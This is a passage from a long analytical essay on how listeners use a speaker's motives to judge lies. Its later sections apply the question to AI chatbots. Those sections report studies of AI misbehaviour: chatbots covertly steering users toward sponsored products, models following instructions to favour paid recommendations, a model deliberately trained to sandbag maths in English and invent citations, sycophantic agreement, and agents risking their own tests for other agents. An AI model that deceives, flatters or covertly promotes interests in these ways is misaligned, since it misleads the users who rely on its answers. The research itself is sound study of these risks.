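Each extra dollar of commission matters less than the one before, so the two theories differ most over small incentives. Per dollar, these should affect an ideal listener more than large incentives do, but they should have no effect on someone whose suspicion they don't trigger.

Average ratings can't show whether listeners weigh motives all the time or believe by default until the motive to deceive is strong enough. Suppose each of 100 buyers trusts the seller completely up to some commission and becomes suspicious above it. If one buyer's limit is $1, another's is $2 and so on up to $100, average belief will fall in a straight line as the commission rises, even though no individual changes gradually. The smooth averages in the credit-card experiments could therefore come from thresholds that differ from person to person.

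A better experiment would give each participant one piece of advice, mention the adviser's incentive in passing, and vary the size of that incentive across many participants. The researchers would measure how far each person acted on the advice and how widely the responses spread. If people start to doubt only when an incentive passes their own threshold, a medium-sized incentive would split them into believers and doubters, perhaps half at 6 on a seven-point scale and half at 3. If they weigh motives gradually, most would be near 4.5. The ratings of Ms. K.'s accusation did spread towards the extremes, but that study tested only one motive and its scale had no midpoint.

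The game in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* could be used to measure trust without mentioning honesty. A player bets on blue or green after seeing a chart of the odds, such as 75% blue and 25% green. An adviser, whose information is correct 80% of the time, then holds up a blue or green card. A player who trusts the adviser completely should follow a green card even against this chart, because 80% is higher than 75%. A player who thinks the advice is right only 70% of the time should ignore the green card here, but follow it when the chart shows 65% blue and 35% green. Researchers could tell players about bonuses of different sizes for the adviser and see at what odds they still follow advice that contradicts the chart.

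Asking participants whether someone is lying would spoil such a test, because in Levine's theory the question would make even the control group, who know of no motive, leave the truth-default. Levine expects people to weigh the evidence after that, much as Street does, so gradual weighing would fit either theory. A high rate of "true" answers would also fit both, since it could be left over from the default or reflect a sensible guess.

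Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, raise a related point about their experiments, in which participants narrowed or widened their eyes. They define suspicion as uncertainty about someone's motives and distrust as a negative expectation about them. All participants knew beforehand that they would be rating truthfulness, and all were moderately suspicious, whichever expression they adopted. The experiments could therefore show what distrust adds to suspicion, but they had no participants who were simply listening.

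Oktar and colleagues avoided the question by asking about the quality of a card. But they also explained what a referral bonus was and had each participant consider four of them, so participants could hardly overlook the adviser's incentive. Someone who would never think about a bonus while chatting with a friend might still lower their rating in the experiment. These experiments are good evidence of how people weigh an incentive they have in mind, but they can't show how often people think of it unprompted. A further test could let participants pay a small sum to check the advice before acting on it. People in the truth-default should see no reason to pay, although the offer itself might make some of them doubt the advice.

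## How well does a motive to lie predict a lie?

According to Levine, listeners are right to assume that people lie only when they have a reason. If he is wrong, neither a trigger for suspicion nor a careful weighing of the speaker's incentives will help listeners much.

### The principle of veracity

The assumption resembles Sissela Bok's principle of veracity in moral philosophy, which holds that lying, unlike telling the truth, requires a justification. For example, someone who gives a tourist correct directions doesn't have to explain why.

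Levine, Kim and Hamel (2010), in *People Lie for a Reason*, tested whether people behave as if they accepted this principle. In the first study, 66 participants chose between honest and deceptive messages for situations in which the truth either served the speaker's purpose or interfered with it. In the second, another 66 wrote their own replies, which the researchers checked for deception. In the third, 126 people had a chance to cheat for money and then answered an interviewer's questions about cheating.

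Speakers were honest in 98.5% to 100% of messages when honesty was enough to achieve their goal, and deceptive in 60.0% to 64.3% when the truth was a problem. The researchers concluded that honest and deceptive people usually want the same things. Everyone in the third study presumably wanted the interviewer to think well of them, but only those who had cheated couldn't achieve this by telling the truth.

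In the second result, about 60% of the people for whom the truth was a problem lied. This isn't the rate among everyone with a visible motive, and an interviewer doesn't know for whom the truth is a problem. If 20 of 100 players cheat and 60% of the cheaters lie, the interviewer will hear 12 lies, although all 100 players want to seem innocent.

The percentage also depends on how awkward the truth is. Two of the studies used imagined situations, and different situations could have produced more or fewer lies. Serota et al. (2010) note in *Prevalence of Lying* that the principle of veracity describes the situations in which people lie, but not how often they lie. According to Levine, a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the same motive may be a much better reason to doubt one speaker than another.

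### Honesty at a cost

Economists traditionally assumed that people lie whenever lying benefits them. Gneezy (2005) tested this in *Deception* with a game in which one player, the sender, knows which of two options pays the other player more and sends a message about it. When a lie earned the sender one dollar and cost the other player one dollar, 36% of senders lied. When it still earned the sender one dollar but cost the other player ten, only 17% lied. When the gain and the loss were both ten dollars, 52% lied. A listener who considered only the sender's gain would have expected the first two groups to lie equally often.

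The largest body of evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result and earns more for some results than for others. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment were $1 and the lowest nothing, an honest group would average 50 cents, a group who all claimed the top payment would average $1, and these participants would have averaged about 62 cents.

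This method can't generally show how many people lied, but a coin toss allows a rough estimate. Suppose heads pays $1, tails pays nothing and 62 of 100 people report heads. About 50 of the 100 will have tossed heads. If nobody with heads reports tails, about 12 of the 50 who tossed tails lied, or 24%. That is much lower than the 60% or so in the studies by Levine, Kim and Hamel, even though lying about the toss is safe and profitable.

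Average reports barely changed with the potential gain from lying, which ranged from a few cents to $50. But in a multiplayer card game described in *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, participants lied more when the truth was unfavourable to them, and more still as the reward rose. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed 565 experiments using four types of task and found that the type of task affected how much people lied. A listener therefore can't assume that doubling a speaker's gain doubles the risk of a lie.

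Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people stay honest. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the result that paid more. When the researchers raised the chance of drawing that result from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. The payments stayed the same, but reporting the higher-paying result looks less suspicious when that result is common. In another experiment, participants exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true result. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

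Listeners are usually less suspicious of a claim that sounds plausible, but a speaker with a motive to lie may also be more willing to tell a lie that sounds plausible. A seller may hesitate to claim that a twenty-year-old car has never had a scratch, but feel comfortable lying that it has had only one owner.

Some speakers may also tell the truth because they expect it to be more convincing. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, asked 276 students to choose whether to record a video about a real news story or one they had made up. The table shows how many chose to make one up.

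| Payment | Sender had to convince a viewer | Sender did not have to convince anyone |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for either video | 6% | 10% |
| $10 for a true video, $20 for a false one | 33% | 82% |

Far fewer students chose to lie for the same extra $10 when they had to be believed to get it. In an earlier experiment, senders guessed that viewers would believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% and 52%, so senders greatly overestimated the advantage of telling the truth.

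That mistake can't fully explain their honesty. A sender with average beliefs would expect to earn $6.70 from a true video (67% of $10) and $10.20 from a false one (51% of $20), yet two thirds chose the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia can explain this by assuming that senders also dislike lying and taking risks. The 82% also needs some caution, because making up a news story for a fixed fee, when nobody has to believe it, is closer to a writing exercise than to a lie.

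### How much should a motive lower belief?

A listener can combine these rates with Bayes' rule. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true before anyone makes it, and that speakers always make the claim when it is true. When it is false, 2% of speakers without a motive to deceive make it anyway, compared with 60% of speakers who have a motive. These rates are close to those in the studies by Levine, Kim and Hamel. If the speaker has no motive, the probability that the claim is true is:

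0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 99.5%

If the speaker has a motive, it is:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 87%

The motive raises the chance of a false claim about 26-fold, from 0.5% to 13%. Hearing the claim should still make the listener more confident that it is true, because two in five speakers with a motive would have kept quiet or admitted the truth if the claim were false.

The result depends heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

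| Chance the claim is true before anyone makes it | After a speaker without a motive makes it | After a speaker with a motive makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 16% |
| 37.5% | 97% | 50% |
| 50% | 98% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 87% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 97% |

At these rates, a claim from a speaker with a motive to lie is more likely false than true only if its initial probability was below 37.5%. A motive matters most for surprising claims. If a claim starts with a one in ten chance of being true, a listener should probably believe it from a stranger but should disbelieve it from someone who profits from it, mainly because it was unlikely to begin with.

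As with the car seller who recommends every car, a motive alone can't push belief below its starting point, here 80%. Belief can fall below that if speakers are less likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. Owners of undamaged cars may not think to mention accidents, while the owner of a repaired car may raise the subject to prevent questions. If 50% of speakers made the claim when it was true and 60% made it when it was false, the probability that it was true would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.12), or 77%. Hearing the claim would then give the listener reason to doubt it more, but only because honest speakers are less likely to bring it up.

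### Why would an innocent person deny it too?

A man accused of murder has a very strong motive to persuade the police that he didn't do it, because he wants to avoid prison. That motive is just as strong whether he is guilty or innocent, so it doesn't help the police tell whether his denial is a lie.

Suppose the other evidence gives a 30% chance that he is guilty, and that all innocent suspects deny the crime, as do 90% of guilty ones. After his denial, the chance that he is guilty is:

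(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) = 28%

A suspect's denial is only weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty suspect would probably deny the crime too. But it would be a mistake to treat the denial as a sign of guilt.

If he stood to inherit the victim's house, that motive for the murder may raise the chance that he is guilty. The detective should include it in the 30%, so it would be wrong to count it again as a reason to distrust the denial.

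In *When to believe lies*, Levine uses himself to illustrate the difference between wanting to be believed and having a reason to lie. He tells readers that he wrote a book on truth-default theory and presumably wants them to believe it, but he doesn't need to lie because he did write it. Readers who don't already know that he wrote it can see only that he wants to be believed.

In Bond and colleagues' clock experiment, by contrast, liars and honest speakers had different incentives. A detective can sometimes find a similar difference by asking for something that would seriously harm only a guilty person, such as a DNA sample. Motives are also useful for comparing witnesses. An alibi from the suspect's mother is weaker evidence than the same alibi from a bus driver who has never met him, because the mother is much more likely than the driver to give it if it is false.

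### Seeing too much self-interest in others

The calculation needs a realistic estimate of how often people with a motive to lie do lie, and people tend to overestimate the power of self-interest. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, Miller and Ratner (1998) asked people whether they would give blood with and without payment, and how many of their peers would. Participants expected payment to matter much more to their peers than it did, judging by the peers' own answers. These were stated intentions, and some people may have been too embarrassed to admit that money mattered to them. But Miller and Ratner found a similar gap for social attitudes. Participants overestimated how far their peers' opinions followed the interests of the peers' own groups.

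Kruger and Gilovich (1999) found a related error, which they called naive cynicism. Husbands and wives each divided up responsibility for good and bad things in their life together, and predicted how their spouse would divide it. They expected their spouses to claim too much credit for the good things and too little blame for the bad, but spouses tended to claim more than their share of both. People probably remember their own part more easily than their partner's, and someone who overstates their part for that reason is making an honest mistake.

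Overestimating the effect of self-interest would not, by itself, make a listener disbelieve a plausible claim. If a listener thinks 95% of motivated speakers would make the claim when it is false, and the true rate is 60%, belief in the example falls from 87% to 81%. To disbelieve the claim outright, the listener would have to make a further error, such as treating the motive as evidence that the claim is false. But for a claim with even odds, the same overestimate reduces belief from 62.5% to 51%, so the listener learns almost nothing from a speaker who deserved some trust.

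Expecting others to be cynical can also make honest people lie. Neuroscience News describes research led by Shoham Choshen-Hillel with lawyers and students in Israel and online participants in the United States and Britain. People who got extremely favourable results expected others to suspect them, and some lied to appear honest, even when it cost them money. For example, someone who wins nearly every round of a private dice game may report fewer wins than they had. A listener who looks for a selfish motive would trust this lie more than the truth, because it goes against the speaker's interest.

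### Lies that benefit someone else

Many lies offer the speaker little or no material gain. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) distinguishes black lies, which benefit the liar at someone else's expense; altruistic white lies, which help another person at a cost to the liar; and Pareto white lies, which benefit both. Someone who looks only for a gain to the speaker will miss altruistic white lies.

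Kind lies may be common. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, report that when people lie in their relationships, they often do so to avoid hurting someone. In hypothetical scenarios in *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults*, participants were more likely to lie for another person's sake than for their own, and more likely to lie to protect someone than to secure a benefit. However, people may find it easier to admit to kind lies than to selfish ones, so these answers could exaggerate the difference.

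Across three studies, *Are Liars Ethical?* found that people considered those who lied to help others more moral than those who told the truth. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer argue in *Prosocial Lies* (2014) that earlier research on how deception harms trust had confused deception with selfishness, because it usually studied selfish lies.

A listener who trusts benevolent speakers can be misled by kind lies. A friend who cares about a cook's feelings has a stronger reason than a stranger to praise a bad meal. Before their video experiments, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia asked 1,011 Americans whether listeners would believe various statements. 71% thought a host would believe a guest who falsely said that dinner was good, but only 46% thought a buyer would believe a car seller who truthfully said that no dog had travelled in the car.

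The motive for a kind lie may depend mostly on the person who hears it. According to *I Like the Food You Made!*, people are most likely to give overly positive feedback to those who want to excel but cope badly with failure. A cook deciding whether to trust a compliment should therefore consider how they themselves usually take criticism, as well as what the guest might want.

Levine can count kindness as a reason to lie, so these lies don't contradict his claim that people lie for a reason. But the more reasons the claim includes, the harder it is to refute, because almost any lie can be explained afterwards by kindness, pride or embarrassment. A reason helps a listener predict a lie only if it was visible beforehand. In the experiments reported in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2025), senders sometimes deceived receivers even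 when the two sides' interests did not conflict, so a listener who looked only for a conflict of interest would have had no warning.

### Hidden motives and selected truths

The motives behind serious lies may be the hardest to see. *Psychometric properties of the CEMA-A questionnaire*, which reviews research on why people lie, reports that most lies people consider serious are meant to cover up a personal fault or a transgression. An employer who doesn't know that money is missing has no reason to wonder why the bookkeeper says the accounts are in order. The employer learns of the motive only by discovering the theft, which also exposes the lie. False confessions can mislead observers in the same way when nobody knows about the pressure behind them.

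Deceivers can also hide what they stand to gain. Suppose that one in ten speakers who seem to have no motive actually has a hidden one. In the earlier example, the share of these speakers who would make a false claim rises from 2% to:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

The listener should then be 98.1% confident in the claim, compared with 99.5% if none of the speakers had a hidden motive. That is still high, but the risk of being wrong is almost four times as great, and about three quarters of the false claims come from the tenth of speakers with a hidden motive. The share of speakers with hidden motives is likely to be larger where deceivers can choose how to present themselves, as in a fraud that depends on the victim thinking the adviser is impartial.

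Some speakers mislead by telling only selected truths, which researchers call paltering. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The researcher's motive is a reason to look for what is missing, since checking the statement would only confirm it.

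Fang and colleagues modelled how a listener could allow for a speaker's bias by considering what else the speaker might have said. A researcher who wanted to promote a drug would have said "most patients improved" if that were true, so "some patients improved" suggests that most did not. In their model, a listener who assumed that speakers only wanted to inform learned quickly from cooperative speakers but was easily misled by speakers who wanted to persuade. A listener who allowed for bias learned more slowly but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuasion.

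Paltering also limits what a listener can learn from the evidence on costly honesty. People who reported a die roll had to choose between the truth and a lie, but a car seller who would never lie about an accident can leave it out. The buyer can ask directly whether the car has ever been in a collision, so that the seller has to admit it, lie or visibly avoid the question.

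## What motives do people attribute to AI systems?

A buyer who doesn't trust a car seller may ask a chatbot about the car. The chatbot earns no commission, so the buyer may see no reason for it to lie. But the company that sells the chatbot wants revenue, and a dealership may pay that company to promote its cars. The buyer could attribute a motive to the chatbot itself, the company or the dealership. Suspecting such a motive can make the buyer believe the chatbot less, even if the suspicion is wrong.

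### Neither selfish nor kind

People seem to attribute weaker intentions to an AI agent than to a human salesperson. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared how customers responded to offers from each. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI agent. When it was better than expected, they responded more favourably if it came from a human. The researchers attribute this to customers seeing the AI agent as neither selfish when it made a worse offer nor kind when it made a better one.

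The journal's announcement, Stone (2022), in *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*, calls this a "blind spot". A company that wants to charge more has the same motive whether a person or a machine announces the price. Customers who resent the price less when it comes from a machine seem to be judging the messenger and overlooking the company.

The projected motive model predicts this if a selfish motive is harder to see in a machine. However, the customers were judging offers, and someone can resent a high price without thinking that anyone has lied.

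The rational model of Oktar and colleagues makes a different prediction, because in that model advice is uninformative if the adviser has neither an incentive nor any benevolence. An ideal listener who believed that an AI system had neither selfish nor kind intentions would therefore ignore its advice. Experiments with chatbots show that people don't ignore it. Perhaps they trust a chatbot as they would a thermometer, because it is usually right. Or they may assume that its maker designed it to help them, in which case the maker's motives matter.

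Other studies suggest that people do consider whose interests a machine serves. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) found across nine studies that people saw AI systems as warmer when the systems pursued interests aligned with human ones. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with the agents when doing so benefited themselves, and did not feel guilty about it. People can evidently expect a machine to behave well without feeling that they owe it something in return.

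In work that first appeared in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Garvey and colleagues found that people attributed stronger intentions to AI agents that looked more human. According to the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience*, a humanlike design can make customers suspicious when an AI system delivers bad news or asks for sensitive information. A chatbot that converses fluently may seem more human than the agents of 2022, so people today could be less likely to overlook an AI system's motives.

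### Can a robot lie?

If people attribute only weak intentions to machines, we might expect them to deny that a machine can lie. Kneer (2021) tested this in *Can a Robot Lie?* with 333 participants in the United States. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to see her, Ken replies that she is not in the hotel. For some participants Ken was an experienced employee, and for others he was an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence. In half of the stories, the manager had gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement was accidentally true.

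| Participants who said that Ken... | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| lied, when the statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| lied, when it was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive, when it was false | 83% | 85% |
| intended to deceive, when it was accidentally true | 97% | 78% |

(The figures for intention are calculated from Kneer's regression results.) The only reliable difference between human and robot was in the last row. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as they blamed the human.

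These answers don't contradict Garvey and colleagues. Kneer told participants what Ken believed and why he might want to send the guest away, so they did not have to think of a motive themselves. The experiment shows that people will call a robot a liar once they have those facts, but it can't show whether a hotel guest would suspect the robot without them.

Ken also had nothing to gain personally, since he lied for the manager's convenience. Kneer worries that people who blame a robot may blame the humans behind it too little, an effect he reports finding in earlier experiments with Michael Stuart. If the effect extends to chatbots, someone who decides that a chatbot lied about a car may blame the company less than it deserves.

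In a 2024 study led by Andres Rosero, a kind purpose made a robot's lie more acceptable, as it does with human lies. The 498 participants each read about one of three deceptions. According to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), 58% thought a robot's lie about something other than itself could be justified. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, explains that this lie spared someone pain. Participants approved least of a robot concealing one of its own abilities, and considered this the most deceptive, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*.

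### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives people a reason to wonder whose interests a chatbot's answers serve. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads, and labels them as sponsored. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that answers will remain "independent and unbiased". Its help pages add that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the model's answers.

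OpenAI extended ChatGPT's advertising programme to 31 European countries on 24 August, bringing the total to 40, according to a1.ro's *ChatGPT introduce reclame pe platformă și în România* (2026). In October, Schoon reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) that OpenAI was testing advertisements that appear while users wait for an answer.

OpenAI's promises imply that it has a motive to show advertisements but none to distort answers. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, is sceptical. He notes that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with consumers, and he expects its advertising to develop as Google's and Facebook's did. The new format is consistent with his prediction that advertising would expand, but it doesn't show that advertisers influence answers. He is suspicious of the company's future conduct but doesn't claim that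 ChatGPT's present answers are dishonest.

A rival can also use its lack of an advertising motive as a selling point. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users* reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is marketing its refusal to run ads.

If a company did want advertisers to influence answers, current models would often comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of the 23 leading models, when gently instructed to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it at about twice the price. The paper also tested prompts that users could write to counter such instructions. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, users can ask for a table, and they can do so without knowing who paid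 for the recommendation or suspecting that anyone did.

### Do people notice sponsored recommendations?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot promotes products. The 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books in the United States, chose a book they expected to receive afterwards. Some used a search engine and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

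After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
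| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of the people in the third group noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. Even fewer may have been suspicious while choosing, before the researchers asked about bias.

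The chatbots mostly promoted sponsored books without lying. They made up facts about sponsored books only 3 percentage points more often than about other books. Far more often, they added caveats to the descriptions of the other books or kept those descriptions flat and cursory, and both practices were associated with participants choosing sponsored books more often. A participant who checked every statement for falsehoods would have missed most of this, as would a buyer dealing with the car seller who mentions the inspection and leaves out the collisions.

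Salvi and colleagues suggest that people see a conversational system as impartial, which would make it easier for the system to steer them, but they didn't measure this perception. The experiment also had no human bookseller, and people might have missed the bias of a friendly one on commission just as often. Another reason for caution is that people also missed the search engine's bias, although it hardly affected their choices.

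Evidence from outside shopping also casts doubt on the idea that people especially trust machines. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that Boissin and colleagues (2025) found a conversation about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI system or to a human. If people believed machines more because they expected them to be more impartial, the conversation should have been more persuasive when they thought they were talking to an AI system.

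### What happens when people learn of the motive?

Salvi and colleagues predicted that the warning and labels would protect people. The share who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labels in February, so the two groups came from different rounds of recruitment.

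After the experiment, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored. Participants had already chosen between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and could now change their minds. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the group that had seen the sponsorship labels all along. People who had used the search engine barely changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues think the people who saw the labels had noticed that a book was sponsored but hadn't taken this into account when judging the chatbot's arguments for it.

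Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a much larger effect with a more explicit disclosure. In July 2026, they had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI system. A third saw the same label, an explanation that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the instructions themselves.

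| What participants saw | Increase in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers could rule out all but a small effect of the AI label alone. This matters for regulation because, since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But the result is little evidence of whether people think machines are impartial, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew.

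Disclosing the aim roughly halved the chatbot's influence (*d* = 0.25, a small effect by the usual standards). Participants who saw the notice also argued more with the chatbot in their heads and were more likely to think it had tried to manipulate them. They did not become noticeably angrier, and they stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

Besides the motive, the notice revealed that the chatbot had instructions not to admit that it was trying to persuade, which is closer to evidence of deception than to a reason for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two, so the whole reduction shouldn't be credited to knowledge of a motive. A smaller change of opinion also isn't necessarily a more accurate one, because participants may have discounted sound arguments along with weak ones.

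In the bookshop, telling the chatbot to persuade people raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over neutral descriptions. The warning and labels removed about a sixth of that increase, while the policy disclosure removed half of the chatbot's effect. Participants in the policy experiment read the chatbot's actual instructions, and a banner reminded them of its aim throughout the conversation. They may also have minded being steered on politics more than on a book, especially since the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others.

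Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that AI systems give listeners little basis for judging the source, which is one part of epistemic vigilance, while fluent prose makes a statement seem trustworthy. His argument is theoretical, with no experiment of his own. The policy experiment supports part of it, since people became more critical once they had information about the source, but it also shows that someone can supply that information.

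### Do people suspect the system or the company?

People who follow a chatbot's advice may have no suspicion, or they may distrust the company while still believing the answer. The bookshop results favour the first explanation, because most participants reported no bias even when asked directly. In the policy experiment, the AI label alone did not make people think worse of the chatbot or the campaign behind it.

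When people did learn of the persuasive aim, they became more suspicious of both the chatbot and the campaign. They rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But the campaign's role was like that of an advertiser using a chatbot, and the researchers did not report what people thought of OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

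Surveys can reveal distrust that doesn't show up in people's choices. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people from April 2025, before advertisements appeared in ChatGPT. Of the participants, 56.3% expected advertisements in chatbots' answers within a year, but 4.2% considered them acceptable and 64.6% considered them unacceptable. More than a third of the responses mentioned trust and objectivity, and one participant feared that people would miss hidden advertisements because they trust AI. The sample is very small, and disliking advertisements is not the same as distrusting the companies that run them. Still, the survey suggests that people can be wary of commercial influence in general and fail to think of it during a particular conversation. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers similarly overlooked a salesperson's motive when it was hard to notice.

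People can also distrust whoever uses an AI system. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust when they disclosed that they had used AI. The researchers attribute this to a sense that using AI was less legitimate, which people can feel without suspecting a motive to deceive. This may explain why AI labels can damage trust in a person or company without making a chatbot less persuasive.

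Von Schenk and Klockmann (2024) found that people showed more concern for a machine's payoff when they knew a human would receive it. Similarly, people may suspect a chatbot of having a motive only once they think about who profits from its advice.

An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same recommendation from either a chatbot or a human. Some participants would be told that nobody gained from the recommendation, some that the company providing the adviser did, and some that an advertiser had paid for it. The researchers would record whether people followed the advice before asking how far they trusted the adviser, the company and the advertiser. If people distrusted the company but followed the chatbot's advice as often as those told that nobody gained, their suspicion of the company would not extend to the advice.

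## Can people judge an AI system by its motives when its goals are hidden?

A buyer may know how a chatbot's maker earns money and still not know what would lead the chatbot to mislead them. Training can make a model more likely to give false answers even when no advertiser or employee wanted them. It can also give the model a goal that it denies having.

### What judging by motive requires

To judge a car seller by motive, a buyer has to know what the seller gains from a sale. It helps if the buyer can imagine being in the seller's place. The judgment is also useful only if the link between having something to gain and lying is fairly stable.

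The closest thing a chatbot has to a sales commission is the reward it received in training. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Users do not see the scores or the reasons for them. A car seller expects a commission on the current sale, whereas a chatbot may be repeating a habit that earned high scores months ago.

Imagining oneself in an AI system's place is an unreliable substitute for knowing its goals. In the card game that Zheng and colleagues studied, people used their own lies as a guide to other people's. This makes some sense when everyone wants the same prize, but AI agents can behave in ways that few people would predict by this method. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that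 risked failing their own tests to gather information for other agents.

The link between gain and lying also varies widely among models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put the same kinds of pressure on different models and found that some lied more than twice as often as others. A single model can also change its behaviour for reasons a user would never think of. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to answer maths questions badly in English but normally in any other language. A user who trusted the model after checking it in French would have had no good reason to do so. The researchers built in this quirk on purpose, so it shows only that such behaviour is possible.

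### Why an answer might be false

Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot whether a car has a reliable gearbox, and the chatbot wrongly says that it does. The same answer could have very different causes:

| Cause of the false answer | Is it a lie? | Would looking for a motive help? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has wrong information | No | No, because there is no intent to deceive |
| Training rewarded agreement, and the buyer has already praised the car | Perhaps, if the chatbot answers differently when nobody has praised the car | Yes, if the buyer knows that training rewards agreement |
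| The chatbot has a concealed goal, such as promoting one manufacturer | Yes, if the chatbot otherwise treats the gearbox as unreliable | Only if the buyer discovers the goal |

A chatbot's output may not reveal whether a false statement was a mistake or deliberate. Chatbots sometimes invent academic citations by mistake, but Cooney and colleagues trained a model to invent them deliberately when it answered questions about AI safety. A reader who checked the citations would find them false in both cases without learning why they had been invented.

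### Training that rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It can develop without anyone intending it. Developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The model then agrees more often, including with people who are wrong.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

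Someone who knew this rate could allow for it. Suppose a model also sides with 90% of people who are in the right, and that half of the people who ask are in the right. If the model takes someone's side, the probability that this person is in the right is:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) = 64%

If the model tells someone they are in the wrong, the probability that it is correct is:

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.10) = 83%

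Criticism from a flattering chatbot is more credible than its approval, much as a speaker is more credible when arguing against their own interest. But users don't know how often one flatters, and in a personal quarrel there is often no agreed answer to check the chatbot against.

### Do people trust a chatbot more when it flatters them?

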